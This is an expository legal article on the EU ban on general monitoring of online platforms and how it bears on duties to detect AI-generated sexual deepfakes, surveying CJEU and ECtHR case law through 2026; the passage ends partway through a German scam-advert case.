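# The ban on general monitoring and the duty to police AI-generated content

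## The ban, the new expectations and why they collide

European Union law forbids public authorities from making online services watch everything their users post, send or store, or search generally for signs of illegal activity. Lawyers call this the ban on general monitoring. It entered EU law through the *Directive on electronic commerce* (2000), usually called the e-Commerce Directive, and is now in Article 8 of the *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, the EU's main law on online intermediaries.

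Courts, regulators and legislators have come to expect online services to find unlawful material themselves, and AI has strengthened that expectation. Platforms and the companies behind image and video generators now face demands to detect, label, block or prevent synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered. The most pressing demands concern sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fakes that show a real person naked or in a sexual act that never happened. A platform cannot find new deepfakes without examining what users upload. A legal duty to examine every upload looks much like the general monitoring that the ban forbids, but lawyers disagree about how similar the two are.

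### Hosts, knowledge and notices

The DSA sorts intermediary services by what they do with information that other people supply. A "mere conduit", such as an internet access provider, transmits it. A "caching" service keeps temporary copies to speed up transmission. A "hosting" service, such as a web host, cloud storage or a social network, stores information at the user's request. A host that also spreads the stored information to the public, as a social network does, is an "online platform" and has extra duties. Email and private messaging services are not online platforms, because the sender picks a limited number of recipients.

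Hosts store more than their staff could read, so EU law exempts them from liability for what users store as long as they have no actual knowledge of the illegal activity or content. This hosting exemption was Article 14 of the e-Commerce Directive and is now Article 6 DSA. When someone claims damages, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. A host that gains such knowledge or awareness keeps the exemption if it "acts expeditiously" to remove the content or disable access to it. The exemption covers every type of liability and every type of illegal content. Losing it does not by itself make the host liable, since other rules of EU or national law decide that. A host cannot invoke the exemption for users who act under its authority or control, and it must have played a neutral role. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled again on the neutral role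 condition in 2025 and 2026.

Recitals, the numbered explanations that precede a law's articles, guide interpretation but are not binding. Under recital 22 of the DSA, a host does not acquire knowledge merely because it is aware, in a general sense, that people also use its service to store illegal content. So a platform keeps its exemption for each sexual deepfake that nobody has pointed out and its own staff have not come across, even if its managers know that such deepfakes circulate on the site.

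Under the notice and action rules in Article 16 DSA, every hosting provider, whatever its size, must offer an electronic channel through which anyone can report a specific item as illegal. A full notice contains an explanation of why the item is illegal, its exact location (normally a web address), the reporter's name and email address, and a statement of good faith. If the notice would let a diligent host see the illegality "without a detailed legal examination", the host has knowledge of that item from then on, and its duty to act quickly begins. The host must decide on notices in a timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective way and tell the reporter the result. If it removes the item, it must give the uploader a statement of reasons.

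### What the ban covers and why it exists

The exemption depends on the ban. If a state could order hosts to inspect everything, hosts would know about most of what they store, and a protection that depends on not knowing would offer them little. Article 15 of the e-Commerce Directive therefore provided that "Member States shall not impose a general obligation on providers" to monitor the information they transmit or store, or to seek out facts that point to illegal activity. States could still require providers to report alleged illegal activities to the authorities and, on request, to help identify customers.

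The DSA replaced that article with Article 8, a single sentence with no exceptions or definitions. It prohibits any general obligation on providers "to monitor the information" they transmit or store, or "actively to seek facts or circumstances indicating illegal activity".

Oruç (2022), in *The Prohibition of General Monitoring Obligation for Video-Sharing Platforms*, traced the thinking behind the ban through Commission and Parliament documents of 1997 to 2003 and found five reasons:

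- The young intermediaries lacked the technical means to monitor so much traffic accurately.
- It seemed unfair to burden businesses that only passed information along.
- The legislature did not want to smother a new industry with rules.
- Monitoring would lead companies to block lawful material, either because their filters made mistakes or because removal was safer for them than a lawsuit.
- A host that looked at everything and missed one illegal file might face the charge that it had known about the file.

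A French law of 2020 illustrates the fourth reason. It gave platforms 24 hours after a notice to remove manifestly illegal hate speech, and one hour for certain terrorist and child abuse material. According to *Platforms, Online Surveillance, and the European Union*, the French Constitutional Council found that the law violated freedom of expression because platforms that had to judge so fast would be inclined to delete whatever anyone reported, illegal or not. The law covered only reported items, and a duty to judge every upload would give platforms the same motive on a far larger scale.

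The ban binds only those who impose monitoring duties. The directive addressed the Member States, including their courts and regulators. Article 8 DSA names no addressee, so on its wording it also covers the European Commission, the EU's executive, when it enforces the DSA. The ban does not stop a company from scanning every upload voluntarily, and under Article 7 a host does not lose its exemption solely because it does so diligently and in good faith. Article 8 is also ordinary legislation, so the European Parliament and the Council can write a scanning duty into a later law, but they would have to take into account the fundamental rights behind the ban, such as privacy and freedom of expression.

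The ban also covers only general obligations. Recital 47 of the e-Commerce Directive confines it to duties "of a general nature" and leaves room for monitoring "in a specific case". Recital 48 goes further and leaves Member States free to require reasonable duties of care from hosts "to detect and prevent certain types of illegal activities". The two recitals are hard to reconcile, because a host that must detect a whole type of illegal activity will probably have to check everything it hosts. Oruç points out that the directive gives no guidance on where a specific obligation ends and a general one begins.

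Recital 30 of the DSA still allows monitoring duties in specific cases but adds that providers should not be under a general monitoring duty, "neither de jure, nor de facto". It also rules out reading the DSA itself as imposing a general obligation to take proactive measures against illegal content. The words "de facto" matter because a rule that never mentions monitoring may still amount to a monitoring duty if a company has no other way to comply.

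Senftleben and Angelopoulos (2020), in *The Odyssey of the Prohibition on General Monitoring Obligations*, attribute much of the confusion about general monitoring to a failure to distinguish monitoring specific content from monitoring *for* specific content. If a court orders a platform to keep one particular photograph offline, the platform may have to compare every new upload with that photograph. On their reading, such a duty is general, however precise the target. The Court of Justice has not always taken this view.

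### How the expectations grew

Kuczerawy (2019), in *To Monitor or Not to Monitor?*, described an EU debate that was moving from the liability of intermediaries towards their responsibility. The paper identified the new copyright directive and a proposed regulation on terrorist content as straining the ban. The Commission had already called for platforms to take more responsibility in 2017. In 2018 it recommended proactive measures and praised automated tools for removing manifestly illegal material.

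Official texts of this sort usually include an assurance that they create no general monitoring obligation. Gosztonyi, Galewska and Školkay (2024), in *Challenges of Monitoring Obligations in the European Union's Digital Services Act*, doubt that this assurance means much. They find it hard to name any tool that would let a provider meet the newer expectations without constantly monitoring its content, even though the Commission stresses that proactive measures are voluntary. Oruç fears that the ban is becoming an "empty shell". Both arguments rest on legal texts, not on evidence of what platforms do. But they identify the weakness in the ban, which is that a platform that risks a fine or a damages award for failing to prevent illegal content may well install a filter even if no statute requires one.

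### What AI generation changes

Before AI image generators became common, platforms could find many illegal images by matching them to known ones. Once someone identified an illegal photograph, software reduced it to a short digital fingerprint, and the platform compared each upload with the fingerprints on file. A newly generated image has no earlier copy to match. To find it, a platform has to judge the content itself: whether the image is sexual, whether AI made it, whether it shows a real person, and whether that person agreed, which cannot be determined from the file alone.

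The volume of uploads makes this harder. If a platform receives 500,000 images a day and a moderator needs ten seconds for each, checking them all would take nearly 1,400 hours of work a day, or about 174 eight-hour shifts. Generators make each additional image almost free to produce, so uploads can grow much faster than any team of moderators. In practice, a platform with a duty to find new deepfakes has to run automated filters.

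AI also makes it less clear that hosts only store other people's files. A user can now generate a picture and publish it on the same service. The exemption covers information that users provide, and recital 18 of the DSA excludes information that comes from the provider itself. A picture that the service's own model made at a user's request does not clearly fit either description. The EU has already begun to apply the DSA's strictest rules to AI services. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, records that in August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large online search engines, a category that, like very large online platforms, starts at 45 million monthly users in the EU.

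Most synthetic content is lawful. Under Article 3 DSA, content is illegal if it breaches EU law or the law of a Member State that complies with EU law, whether or not AI made it. Lawful synthetic content includes advertisements, film effects, satire and retouched holiday pictures. Even a filter that detected AI-generated images perfectly would not show which of them were illegal.

These changes have weakened some of the five reasons for the ban, but not all of them. Platforms have automated tools that their predecessors in 2000 lacked, and the largest hardly need protection as an infant industry. It is also hard to see why a monitoring burden would be unfair to a service that supplied the generator. The concern about over-blocking, however, looks at least as strong as it did then. According to *Platforms, Online Surveillance, and the European Union*, algorithmic moderation removes or demotes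 some harmless posts and leaves some unlawful ones up. There is little reason to expect it to do better with deepfakes, whose lawfulness often depends on consent.

### One deepfake on a mid-sized platform

In a hypothetical case, an accountant with no public profile is targeted by a former classmate. He or she copies one of her holiday photographs, uses an app to turn it into a nude, and posts the result under her name on an image forum with eight million monthly users in the EU. This is illegal in her country. The forum's software stores the file and recommends it to other users, but no employee sees it. Four days later a colleague tells her. She sends the forum the exact address of the picture and explains that it is a fake and that she never agreed to it. The forum could hardly have learned either fact from the image alone. Now that it knows, it must act quickly or lose its exemption.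 By the time she reports the picture, hundreds of people have seen it, and some have saved it.

Probably nobody was under a duty to find the picture during those four days. The classmate broke the law but will not report himself. The forum did not know about the file, and Article 8 DSA prevents the authorities from ordering it to watch all uploads for images of this kind. A court can order the removal of a particular item, but under Article 9 the order must let the provider identify and locate the content, which normally means that somebody has already found it. The Commission can press the very largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including gender-based violence. The forum is far too small to be one of them, and as Peers explains, smaller platforms have fewer obligations and answer to national authorities. The company behind the app made the image possible,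 but it never stored the post, and its duties come mainly from other laws, such as the EU's AI Act.

On a plain reading of these texts, the woman in the picture is the only person likely to find it. In recent judgments and newer statutes, courts and legislators have tried to give someone else the duty to find such pictures. Whether they can depends on what the ban forbids, which duties fall outside it, and whether filters can do what they require.

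## What counts as general monitoring: the courts' test

The legislation does not define general monitoring, so the Court of Justice has worked out its meaning case by case, mainly in five judgments between 2011 and 2022. The disputes concerned cosmetics, pirated music, an insult to a politician and copyright filters. None involved AI, but the Court's reasoning governs most of what a judge could order the image forum to do for the accountant.

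### Five judgments

In *L'Oréal SA v eBay International AG* (2011), the cosmetics company had sued eBay and several individual sellers over 17 items on eBay's British site. Two were counterfeits. The others were testers and similar goods never intended for sale, or goods L'Oréal had meant for North America. The English High Court asked whether national courts must be able to order a marketplace to prevent future infringements as well as end existing ones. eBay argued that an order could cover only specific, clearly identified infringements.

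The Court disagreed with eBay and held that national courts must be able to order measures against further infringements of the same kind, even if the marketplace is not itself liable. But a court may not make the marketplace actively monitor all the data of each of its customers to prevent any future infringement. Article 15 of the e-Commerce Directive forbids that, and the EU directive on enforcing intellectual property rights requires measures to be fair, proportionate and not excessively costly. A court also may not permanently ban all sales of a brand's goods on the site. It may, for example, order the marketplace to suspend a seller who has infringed a trade mark, to stop that seller from doing it again. This does not require the marketplace to inspect anyone else's listings. The Court added that eBay would lose the hosting exemption for offers that it had helped to optimise or promote.

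*Scarlet v SABAM* (2011), usually called *Scarlet Extended*, followed four months later. SABAM, a Belgian society that manages the rights of authors and composers, had found that customers of the internet access provider Scarlet were downloading its music through peer-to-peer networks without paying. A Brussels court appointed an expert, who reported many technical obstacles to filtering but could not entirely rule out that it was feasible. In 2007 the court ordered Scarlet to make it impossible for customers to send or receive SABAM's music by peer-to-peer software, or pay a periodic penalty. Scarlet appealed, and the appeal court asked whether EU law allowed such an order.

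The Court of Justice found that the filter would require Scarlet to pick out the peer-to-peer traffic from all its customers' communications, find the files in which rightholders claimed rights, determine which of those files customers were sharing unlawfully, and block them. Scarlet would have to actively observe everything on the network, which amounted to general monitoring. The Court reached the same result under the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights. A costly, permanent filter at Scarlet's own expense, protecting even works that nobody had yet created, would seriously infringe the company's freedom to conduct a business. The filter would also process customers' IP addresses, which are personal data. And it "might not distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content", because whether a transfer is lawful depends on copyright exceptions that differ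 between Member States, and some works are free for anyone to share.

Scarlet only transmitted data, but in *SABAM v Netlog* (2012) the same society sued a host, a social network that tens of millions of people used every day. SABAM wanted Netlog to stop making SABAM's repertoire available through users' profiles or pay €1,000 for each day of delay. Netlog replied that it could comply only by filtering most of what it stored, for all users and without a time limit, and SABAM did not contradict this. The Court repeated its reasoning from *Scarlet* almost word for word and found that such an order would require general monitoring. Judges therefore could not order either hosts or access providers to install a blanket copyright filter.

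The ruling that did most to loosen the ban was *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019), a defamation case. In April 2016 a Facebook user shared an article about the Austrian Greens' refugee policy, with a photograph of Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, who chaired the party's parliamentary group, and added a comment that the Austrian courts found insulting and defamatory. She asked Facebook in July to delete the comment, and it did not. In December a Vienna court ordered the company to stop publishing photographs of her if the accompanying text made the same allegations, in the same or equivalent words. Facebook then blocked the original post in Austria. The appeal court upheld the order for identical allegations but limited it, for equivalent ones, to posts brought to Facebook's attention. The Austrian Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how far such an order could go.

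The Court answered that a judge may order a host to remove or block content identical to content that a court has declared illegal, whoever posted it. This is monitoring in a specific case, because a court has examined a particular piece of information and found it unlawful, and there is a real risk that others will repost it on a social network. The order may also cover equivalent content, since otherwise users could evade it by changing a few words and the victim would have to sue repeatedly. But equivalent posts must convey essentially the same message and contain elements that the order specifies, such as the victim's name. Any differences in wording must not require the host to make an "independent assessment" of the content. The order may apply worldwide, within the limits of international law.

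IRIS Legal Observations, a European journal on media law, reported mixed reactions to the ruling. Facebook and digital rights activists criticised "equivalent content" as a vague concept, while others welcomed the ruling because they thought it spared hosts from searching all content. That interpretation is hard to understand, because Facebook cannot find a reposted insult without checking everybody's posts. The free expression organisation ARTICLE 19 recognised this immediately and warned that national courts could now compel platforms to filter automatically.

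In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), Poland challenged Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive, which removes the hosting exemption for copyright from large content-sharing platforms. If a user uploads a protected work without permission, the platform is liable unless it made its best efforts to obtain a licence and to keep out specific works for which rightholders had given it the necessary information. It must also act quickly on notices and try to stop the reported works from returning. Paragraph 8 adds that none of this may lead to a general monitoring obligation. Poland asked the Court to annul the duties to keep works out, arguing that platforms could fulfil them only by filtering everything before publication.

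The Court agreed with Poland that the duties in effect required platforms to review uploads in advance. At the hearing, none of the law's defenders could name an alternative to automatic tools. The Court held the legislature responsible for the resulting restriction of free expression, although Article 17 lets platforms choose their measures. It upheld the law because of its safeguards. Platforms need to act only on information from rightholders, and users can complain and obtain human review. Platforms must also ensure that lawful uploads stay available, whereas they need only make their best efforts to keep infringing works out.

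The law's defenders had disagreed about this safeguard, as Kluwer Copyright Blog's *CJEU upholds Article 17* (2022) recounts. France and Spain thought that platforms could block every match and leave it to users to complain. The Commission, the Parliament and the Council replied that lawful uploads had to get through from the start, and the Court agreed. It also interpreted paragraph 8 to mean that nobody can require a platform to block content if the platform would first have to assess independently whether it is unlawful. The Court thus upheld a system that checks uploads in bulk, under an article that forbids general monitoring. It never explicitly said that scanning every upload is compatible with the ban, but the outcome makes little sense otherwise.

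### The working test

The judgments give no formula, but the same considerations recur. One is that the order has to define its target precisely. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, it was enough to name a person and specify a particular statement and the circumstances in which a court had condemned it. SABAM's whole repertoire, including music not yet written, was too imprecise a target.

The host must also be able to comply without judging legality itself, and this has been the most important consideration since 2019. In his July 2021 opinion in *Poland v Parliament and Council*, Advocate General Henrik Saugmandsgaard Øe, a member of the Court who proposed a non-binding solution to the judges, argued that intermediaries generally lack the expertise for such decisions. Above all, he argued, they lack independence, because a company that faces heavy liability for leaving content up will choose to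 remove it. He concluded that a host should have to filter only content that a court has found illegal or that is manifestly illegal even without context. The Court did not repeat the phrase about manifest illegality in its judgment, but it agreed that hosts cannot be required to assess legality independently.

In *Glawischnig-Piesczek* the Court treated automated tools as a point in favour of an order, since a host that uses them need not make its own assessment. This is the weakest part of the reasoning. The Court had just said that a defamatory post is illegal because of its message, not its particular words, and critics quoted in Reed Smith's *Monitoring online content* (2019) objected that people would have to interpret that message. The judges cited no evidence that software could interpret it. For images, the assumption holds better when software compares a file with a known one than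 when it has to classify a new one.

Finally, a filter must not block lawful uploads to any serious extent. The Court relied on this in *Scarlet* and *Netlog* and confirmed it in *Poland*, but it set no acceptable error rate. Saugmandsgaard Øe would tolerate a negligible number of false positives and forbid automatic tools with a significant false positive rate. He also rejected the argument that a later complaint repairs the damage, because many users would not complain and a post about current events may be worthless by the time the platform restores it.

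Cost and duration mattered a great deal in *Scarlet* and *Netlog*, where the company would have had to pay for a permanent system. They have mattered less since. The Court set no time limit on the Austrian order and did not ask what it would cost Facebook, perhaps because the company is so large. A small forum could still reasonably raise both points.

### The dispute over what makes monitoring general

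Lawyers disagree about whether a monitoring duty becomes general because of how much the host must search or because of how vaguely the order describes what it must find. Senftleben and Angelopoulos go by the amount searched, even when the target is a single photograph. Saugmandsgaard Øe would call a search for one photograph specific. He acknowledged that the Court had moved toward his view, shifting its focus from how much information is inspected to how specific the search is.

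The stricter view rests first on the wording of Article 8 DSA, which forbids a general duty to monitor "the information" that providers store. A host that compares every upload with one photograph does monitor all of it. The early judgments relied on this argument, as did *McFadden* (2016), which concerned the operator of an open wireless network. As Saugmandsgaard Øe summarised it, the Court refused to let a judge make the operator monitor all the information passing through, even to block copies of a single musical work. The second argument is practical. Each order may be precise, but a platform that has received ten thousand of them permanently filters everything its users post, which those users can hardly distinguish from general surveillance.

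The best reply to the stricter view is that it would leave courts with very little power to prevent infringements, a power that the e-Commerce Directive expressly preserves. A host cannot know that a banned picture has come back unless it compares new uploads with the old one. Saugmandsgaard Øe argued that calling this general monitoring would ignore the technology that makes such filtering possible and deprive the legislature of a useful tool against illegal content. Matching is also a mild form of inspection, because the host learns nothing about a file that does not match except that it is not the banned one.

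Courts have narrower options that both camps would accept. They can order the host to suspend the offender, as in *L'Oréal*, or to monitor only that person's uploads. The Austrian Supreme Court had asked separately about an order covering only the original user's posts. The Court of Justice allowed an order covering all users, because anyone could copy the comment. The accountant faces the same risk, since anyone who saved her picture could upload it again.

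For now, the case law better supports the second reading. The older judgments also fit it more easily than they first appear to, because the orders would have required Scarlet and Netlog to decide for themselves which files were unlawful, and such orders would fail today too. Only *McFadden* is hard to reconcile with the second reading. But the Court has never announced that it changed its approach. Its reasoning in *Glawischnig-Piesczek* did not mention *Scarlet* or *Netlog*, and it cited *Netlog* with approval in *Poland*. A future bench would therefore find plenty of support for returning to the stricter view.

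### Does the ban bind the EU legislature?

The ban stands in ordinary legislation, but Saugmandsgaard Øe was inclined to regard it as a general principle of law governing the internet, which binds the EU legislature as well as the Member States. He relied on Article 52 of the Charter, under which a law may restrict a fundamental right proportionately but may never destroy the right's essence. He wrote that public authorities would attack the essence of free expression if they made the large platforms search preventively for any kind of illegal or undesirable information, and that no objective could then justify the law.

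The judges examined Article 17 for proportionality, which leaves more room for balancing than the general principle they did not adopt. They repeated that a filter that cannot adequately separate lawful from unlawful content violates the Charter. They also required clear rules and minimum safeguards against abuse, with more safeguards where an automated process interferes with rights. So the legislature may change Article 8, but it cannot order platforms to install a filter that blocks a lot of lawful speech.

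The difference between the two positions may matter less for deepfakes than it seems. Saugmandsgaard Øe's absolute limit applies to searches for *any* kind of illegal content. He accepted that the legislature may require certain intermediaries to search for specific illegal information if the duty is proportionate. A statute covering only sexual deepfakes would probably be specific enough, and its validity would then depend on how accurate the filters are and what remedies users have.

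### The European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU institution, applies the European Convention on Human Rights and has accepted more proactive moderation than the EU case law suggests. *Delfi v Estonia* (2015) concerned one of Estonia's largest news portals. Readers posted threats and hateful remarks under a 2006 article about a ferry company, targeting one of its owners. Delfi deleted the comments about six weeks later, on the day his lawyers complained. The Estonian courts still awarded him €320 in damages, and the human rights court found no violation of free expression. In its view, a large commercial portal could be liable for failing to remove clearly unlawful comments without delay, even if nobody had reported them.

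*Sanchez v France* (2023) went further in one respect, because the defendant was an individual user. Julien Sanchez, a local politician standing for parliament, had not removed other people's hateful comments about Muslims from his public Facebook wall. A French court fined him, and the Strasbourg court accepted the conviction. The judges remarked that some moderation or automatic filtering would be desirable to identify clearly unlawful comments quickly, even without a complaint from the victim.

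These rulings do not authorise what EU law forbids. The Strasbourg court asks whether a state went too far in punishing someone for failing to moderate. It found that Estonia and France had not, which permits such liability but does not require it. The Charter also expressly allows EU law to protect expression more strongly than the Convention does. The facts were also far from ordinary hosting. The Estonian courts had treated Delfi as a publisher rather than a neutral intermediary, so the ban did not protect it. The Strasbourg court said that its ruling did not concern social media platforms that offer no content of their own.

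The two courts are closer on the kind of content involved. As Saugmandsgaard Øe noted, *Delfi* dealt with clearly unlawful comments, and in later cases the Strasbourg court held that states cannot require monitoring for content whose illegality depends on context. A threat of violence is usually apparent from its words, but a nude picture of an adult does not show whether the person agreed to it. *Delfi* and *Sanchez* therefore offer less support for a general search for sexual deepfakes than they first seem to.

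### Five possible orders

Suppose the accountant wins in court and the judge wants to keep such images off the forum. The table applies the test to progressively broader orders. None of the five judgments concerned a synthetic image, so the answers rest on analogy and are not settled law.

| Order | Target | Who judges legality? | Risk to lawful uploads | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block this file | One image that a court has examined | The court | Very small | Clearly allowed |
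| Block near-copies | Slightly altered versions of that image | The court | Small | Allowed if the changes are trivial |
| Block any sexual deepfake of this named person | One person, but new images | Partly the host | Considerable | Undecided |
| Block all sexual deepfakes | A whole category | The host | Large | Clearly barred for courts and Member States |
| Label all synthetic content | A whole category, mostly lawful | Nobody | Wrong labels, no blocking | Undecided |

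An order to block a specific file is like the order in *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, except that it concerns a picture instead of a comment. The court has examined the image and found it illegal, and software can recognise identical copies. Article 6 DSA preserves courts' power to require a host to prevent an infringement, and Article 8 repeats the old ban in nearly the same words, so the ruling should apply under the DSA too. Under *L'Oréal*, the judge could also order the forum to suspend the classmate's account.

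The forum should block near-copies of the picture, because cropping, compressing or mirroring it does not change its message. In the copyright context, Saugmandsgaard Øe counted a reversed image or a change of format as equivalent, provided that the public would not distinguish the result from the original. The order should define what counts as a near-copy, and the forum should set its matching threshold so that ordinary holiday photographs of the same beach get through. If someone puts the accountant's face on a different body, the result is a new image, not a near-copy, however similar the insult is.

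**Block any sexual deepfake of this named person.** The arguments for and against this order are finely balanced. In its favour, it names the victim, and an order limited to one file is nearly useless when a generator can produce a different picture in seconds. The Court allowed orders to cover equivalent content in 2019 to spare victims repeated lawsuits. Against it, no judge has seen the new images, so the forum would have to decide whether each one shows the accountant or someone who resembles her, whether it is sexual, and whether it is fake.

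A judge could make some of these decisions in advance. If the court finds that the claimant has consented to no sexual images of herself, real or synthetic, the forum no longer has to decide whether she consented or whether an image is AI-generated. It only has to recognise her face and detect nudity, and the reference photographs she supplies would serve much the same purpose as a rightholder's information under Article 17. The order would then come close to what the Court has accepted. The remaining obstacle is that the forum would have to run face recognition on everybody in every upload. The Court objected in *Scarlet* to the systematic collection of IP addresses, and biometric data are far more sensitive. Such an order has a fair chance of being upheld if it is temporary and a human reviews the matches, but the outcome is uncertain.

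A duty to **block all sexual deepfakes** resembles the filter in *Scarlet* and *Netlog* because it covers all users, has no end date and looks for items that do not yet exist. The forum would also have to judge consent, even if sexual deepfakes were called manifestly illegal. Consent makes no difference where the image shows a child, which is one reason legislators have gone further there. A national court or parliament that imposed this duty on hosts would breach Article 8. Recital 48 of the e-Commerce Directive mentions duties of care to detect certain types of illegal activity, but it cannot override the article. The EU legislature could try to impose the duty, subject to the Charter. In *Russmedia* (2025), the Court opened another way around the ban through data protection law.

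An order to **label all synthetic content** fits the case law badly, because every judgment concerned the blocking or removal of unlawful material. Labelling blocks nothing and doesn't require the host to judge legality. But Article 8 forbids any general obligation to monitor stored information, whatever the purpose. Only its separate ban on obligations to seek facts mentions illegal activity. A forum that had to run every upload through an AI detector would be monitoring generally, since "synthetic" describes an open category rather than a particular item. On the wording alone, such a duty looks barred. A court might still uphold a lighter duty to display a label when a file already carries a mark identifying it as AI-generated, because reading a mark involves little more than the technical processing that every upload undergoes.

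## Which platforms can still rely on the ban

The orders a judge might make against the image forum all depend on the forum being a host. That has been doubtful since 16 June 2026, when the Court of Justice ruled that a service is not hosting if its algorithm controls how users' information spreads, and that such a service loses both the hosting exemption and the protection of the ban on general monitoring. The forum's software recommends pictures, as does that of nearly every large social network. Whether these services keep the two protections depends on whether their role is neutral, a condition that the Court has developed since 2010 and that the articles on hosting do not mention.

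### How active a neutral host may be

The condition comes from *Google France* (2010), in which Louis Vuitton and other trade mark owners sued Google over keyword advertising. Advertisers could pay to have their links appear when someone searched for a brand name, and some of them sold imitations. The Court held that Google could rely on the hosting exemption if its conduct was "merely technical, automatic and passive", so that it neither knew about nor controlled the information it stored. The Court took this wording from recital 42 of the e-Commerce Directive. In the eBay case, Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen objected that the legislature had written this recital for services that transmit or cache data, not for hosts, but the Court kept the test.

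Under this test, a platform could be quite active and still keep the exemption. The Court noted that Google controlled the conditions under which advertisements appeared and ranked them partly by what advertisers paid. Yet Google did not lose the exemption merely by charging for the service or matching keywords with search terms. The relevant question was whether it had helped write the advertisements or choose the keywords. The eBay ruling used the same reasoning, since a marketplace that helps a seller optimise an offer influences the offer itself.

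In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the Court applied the test to a modern video platform. A music producer had sued YouTube over recordings that users had uploaded, and the publisher Elsevier had sued the file-hosting service Cyando. The Court held that YouTube's automatic indexing, search function and recommendations based on users' profiles did not show that it knew of specific illegal uploads. It also held that YouTube did not take on an active role by running software to detect infringing videos. Saugmandsgaard Øe, again the Advocate General, had proposed asking whether the provider has "intellectual control" of the content, meaning that it makes the content its own.

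Platforms could reasonably conclude that they were free to rank and recommend, but in that judgment the Court dealt mainly with knowledge and hardly examined whether ranking might amount to control.

### The driving app

The French company Coyote System runs a navigation app that passes on drivers' reports of accidents, traffic jams and speed cameras. A French decree let the authorities forbid such services, in a limited area and for a limited time, to relay reports that could reveal alcohol and drug tests or certain police operations. One example is the search for a suspect in a serious crime (García Vidal, 2026, *Derogations from the principle of supervision in the home Member State*). Coyote asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the decree, arguing among other things that it imposed general monitoring. The Conseil d'État referred the case to the Court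 of Justice, which joined it with a challenge by two Czech companies to French age checks on pornographic websites.

In September 2025, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar proposed a narrow ground for deciding the case. In his view, Coyote was not a host because its algorithm turned drivers' reports into a new layer of information rather than simply storing them and passing them on. This reasoning would have posed little risk to a social network that shows posts as their authors wrote them.

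The judges took a broader approach, according to the CJEU's *Monthly Case Law Digest June 2026* (2026). They began with neutrality but held that knowledge and control are "alternative and independent of each other". A provider that controls stored information therefore loses the exemption even if automation means it never learns what the information is.

Simkins' *Algorithmic control over user uploads can remove hosting safe harbour*, a law firm's commentary, explains from paragraphs 110 to 112 of the judgment that an algorithm is enough to give the provider control. A provider has control if its algorithm determines when, how and in what order users' information goes out, for the benefit of the provider or its service. If the algorithm sets in advance when information will or will not go out, it doesn't matter that nobody at the company later promotes, changes or deletes anything. Categorising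 and indexing information to make it easier to find does not amount to control.

The Court then concluded that a service with this kind of control is not hosting, because it does not consist of storing information for users, so the ban on general monitoring in Article 15 of the e-Commerce Directive does not protect it. The article's wording supports this, since it covered providers only "when providing the services covered by Articles 12, 13 and 14".

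The Court left it to the Conseil d'État to decide whether Coyote is a host, and added that France could impose the prohibition even if it is. Authorities had defined the forbidden reports so precisely that the app could block them automatically without examining the content of the messages, so the prohibition required only specific monitoring. The Court could have rejected the monitoring objection on this ground alone, without deciding the question of neutrality.

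The alternative ground also broadens the idea of specific monitoring. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, a judge had examined a particular statement and found it unlawful. Here an administrative authority bans messages that drivers have not yet sent, and identifies them by place, time and subject. This change does little for victims of deepfakes. An app can suppress reports from a stretch of road without assessing any of them, but a forum cannot use location to identify which pictures are fakes made without consent.

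### Do ranked feeds lose both protections?

Several lawyers think the ruling reaches ordinary social media. Conventus Law writes in *The end of the hosting defence as we know it* that the defence has been "largely swept away", and expects platforms to choose between aggressive automated moderation and considerable legal risk. D Young & Co, an intellectual property firm, reads the judgment as allowing states to require active monitoring from platforms outside the exemption. FitzGerald (2026) writes in *Zombie Formalism in Luxembourg* that the ruling, taken at face value, "eviscerates" the European counterpart of Section 230, the American statute that shields websites from liability for what users post.

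Other firms read the judgment more cautiously. Matheson's *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms* notes that the Court cited *YouTube and Cyando* without overturning it, and concludes that basic recommendation, categorisation and indexing remain compatible with neutrality. On this view, a provider loses the exemption only if its algorithm goes further and serves the provider's own interest, which the national court decides on the facts. De Bandt's *Joined cases WebGroup (C-188/24) and Coyote (C-190/24)* also limits the loss to algorithms that go beyond categorising or indexing.

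The cautious reading is more faithful to the judgment, but even under it, few platforms may still be able to rely on the ban. A feed that predicts which post will keep a user scrolling determines the order of priority, and it does so in the interest of a company that sells advertising. If any commercial benefit satisfied the phrase about the provider's own interest, the phrase would exclude very little. It could exclude more if courts used it to distinguish a ranking that the provider designs for its own ends from one that the user picks, such as sorting by date or distance. The Court did not explain which it meant. The CJEU's press release, *Member States may require age verification for users of pornographic websites* (2026), omits both the provider's interest and the exception for indexing, which probably encouraged the more alarmed reactions.

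The readings sort common services as follows. Apart from the advertising row, the entries are inferences from the wording, not rulings.

| Service or feature | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Web host or cloud storage | Keeps both protections | Keeps both protections |
| Feed in order of posting | Probably keeps both | Keeps both |
| Search by keyword or category | Probably keeps both | Keeps both |
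| Suggestions based on a user's preferences | Loses both | Keeps both, unless the ranking mainly serves the provider |
| Feed ranked to hold attention | Loses both | Depends on the facts, and loss is likely |
| Adverts placed by the platform's algorithm | Loses both | Depends on the facts; a German court has refused the exemption |

The same company can appear in more than one row. The Court has always tied neutrality to particular information, so eBay stood to lose the exemption only for the offers it had promoted. If courts keep to this approach, a social network could still be exempt as a host for photographs in a user's private album but lose the exemption for posts that its feed selects.

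The Frankfurt Regional Court decided the German case in the last row on 16 September 2026. *Meta, Scam Ads and the Shrinking Scope of the Hosting Exemption* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026) reports that fraudsters had promoted investments on Facebook and Instagram using the name and logo of Finanzfluss, a financial education company, and the name and face of its co-founder Thomas Kehl. The claimants reported more than 250 infringements in a single month. Meta took the reported items down, sometimes after weeks, but new ones appeared almost daily. Finanzfluss had to assign a full-time employee to monitoring and reporting. Meta argued that it was a neutral host that only supplied technical infrastructure.

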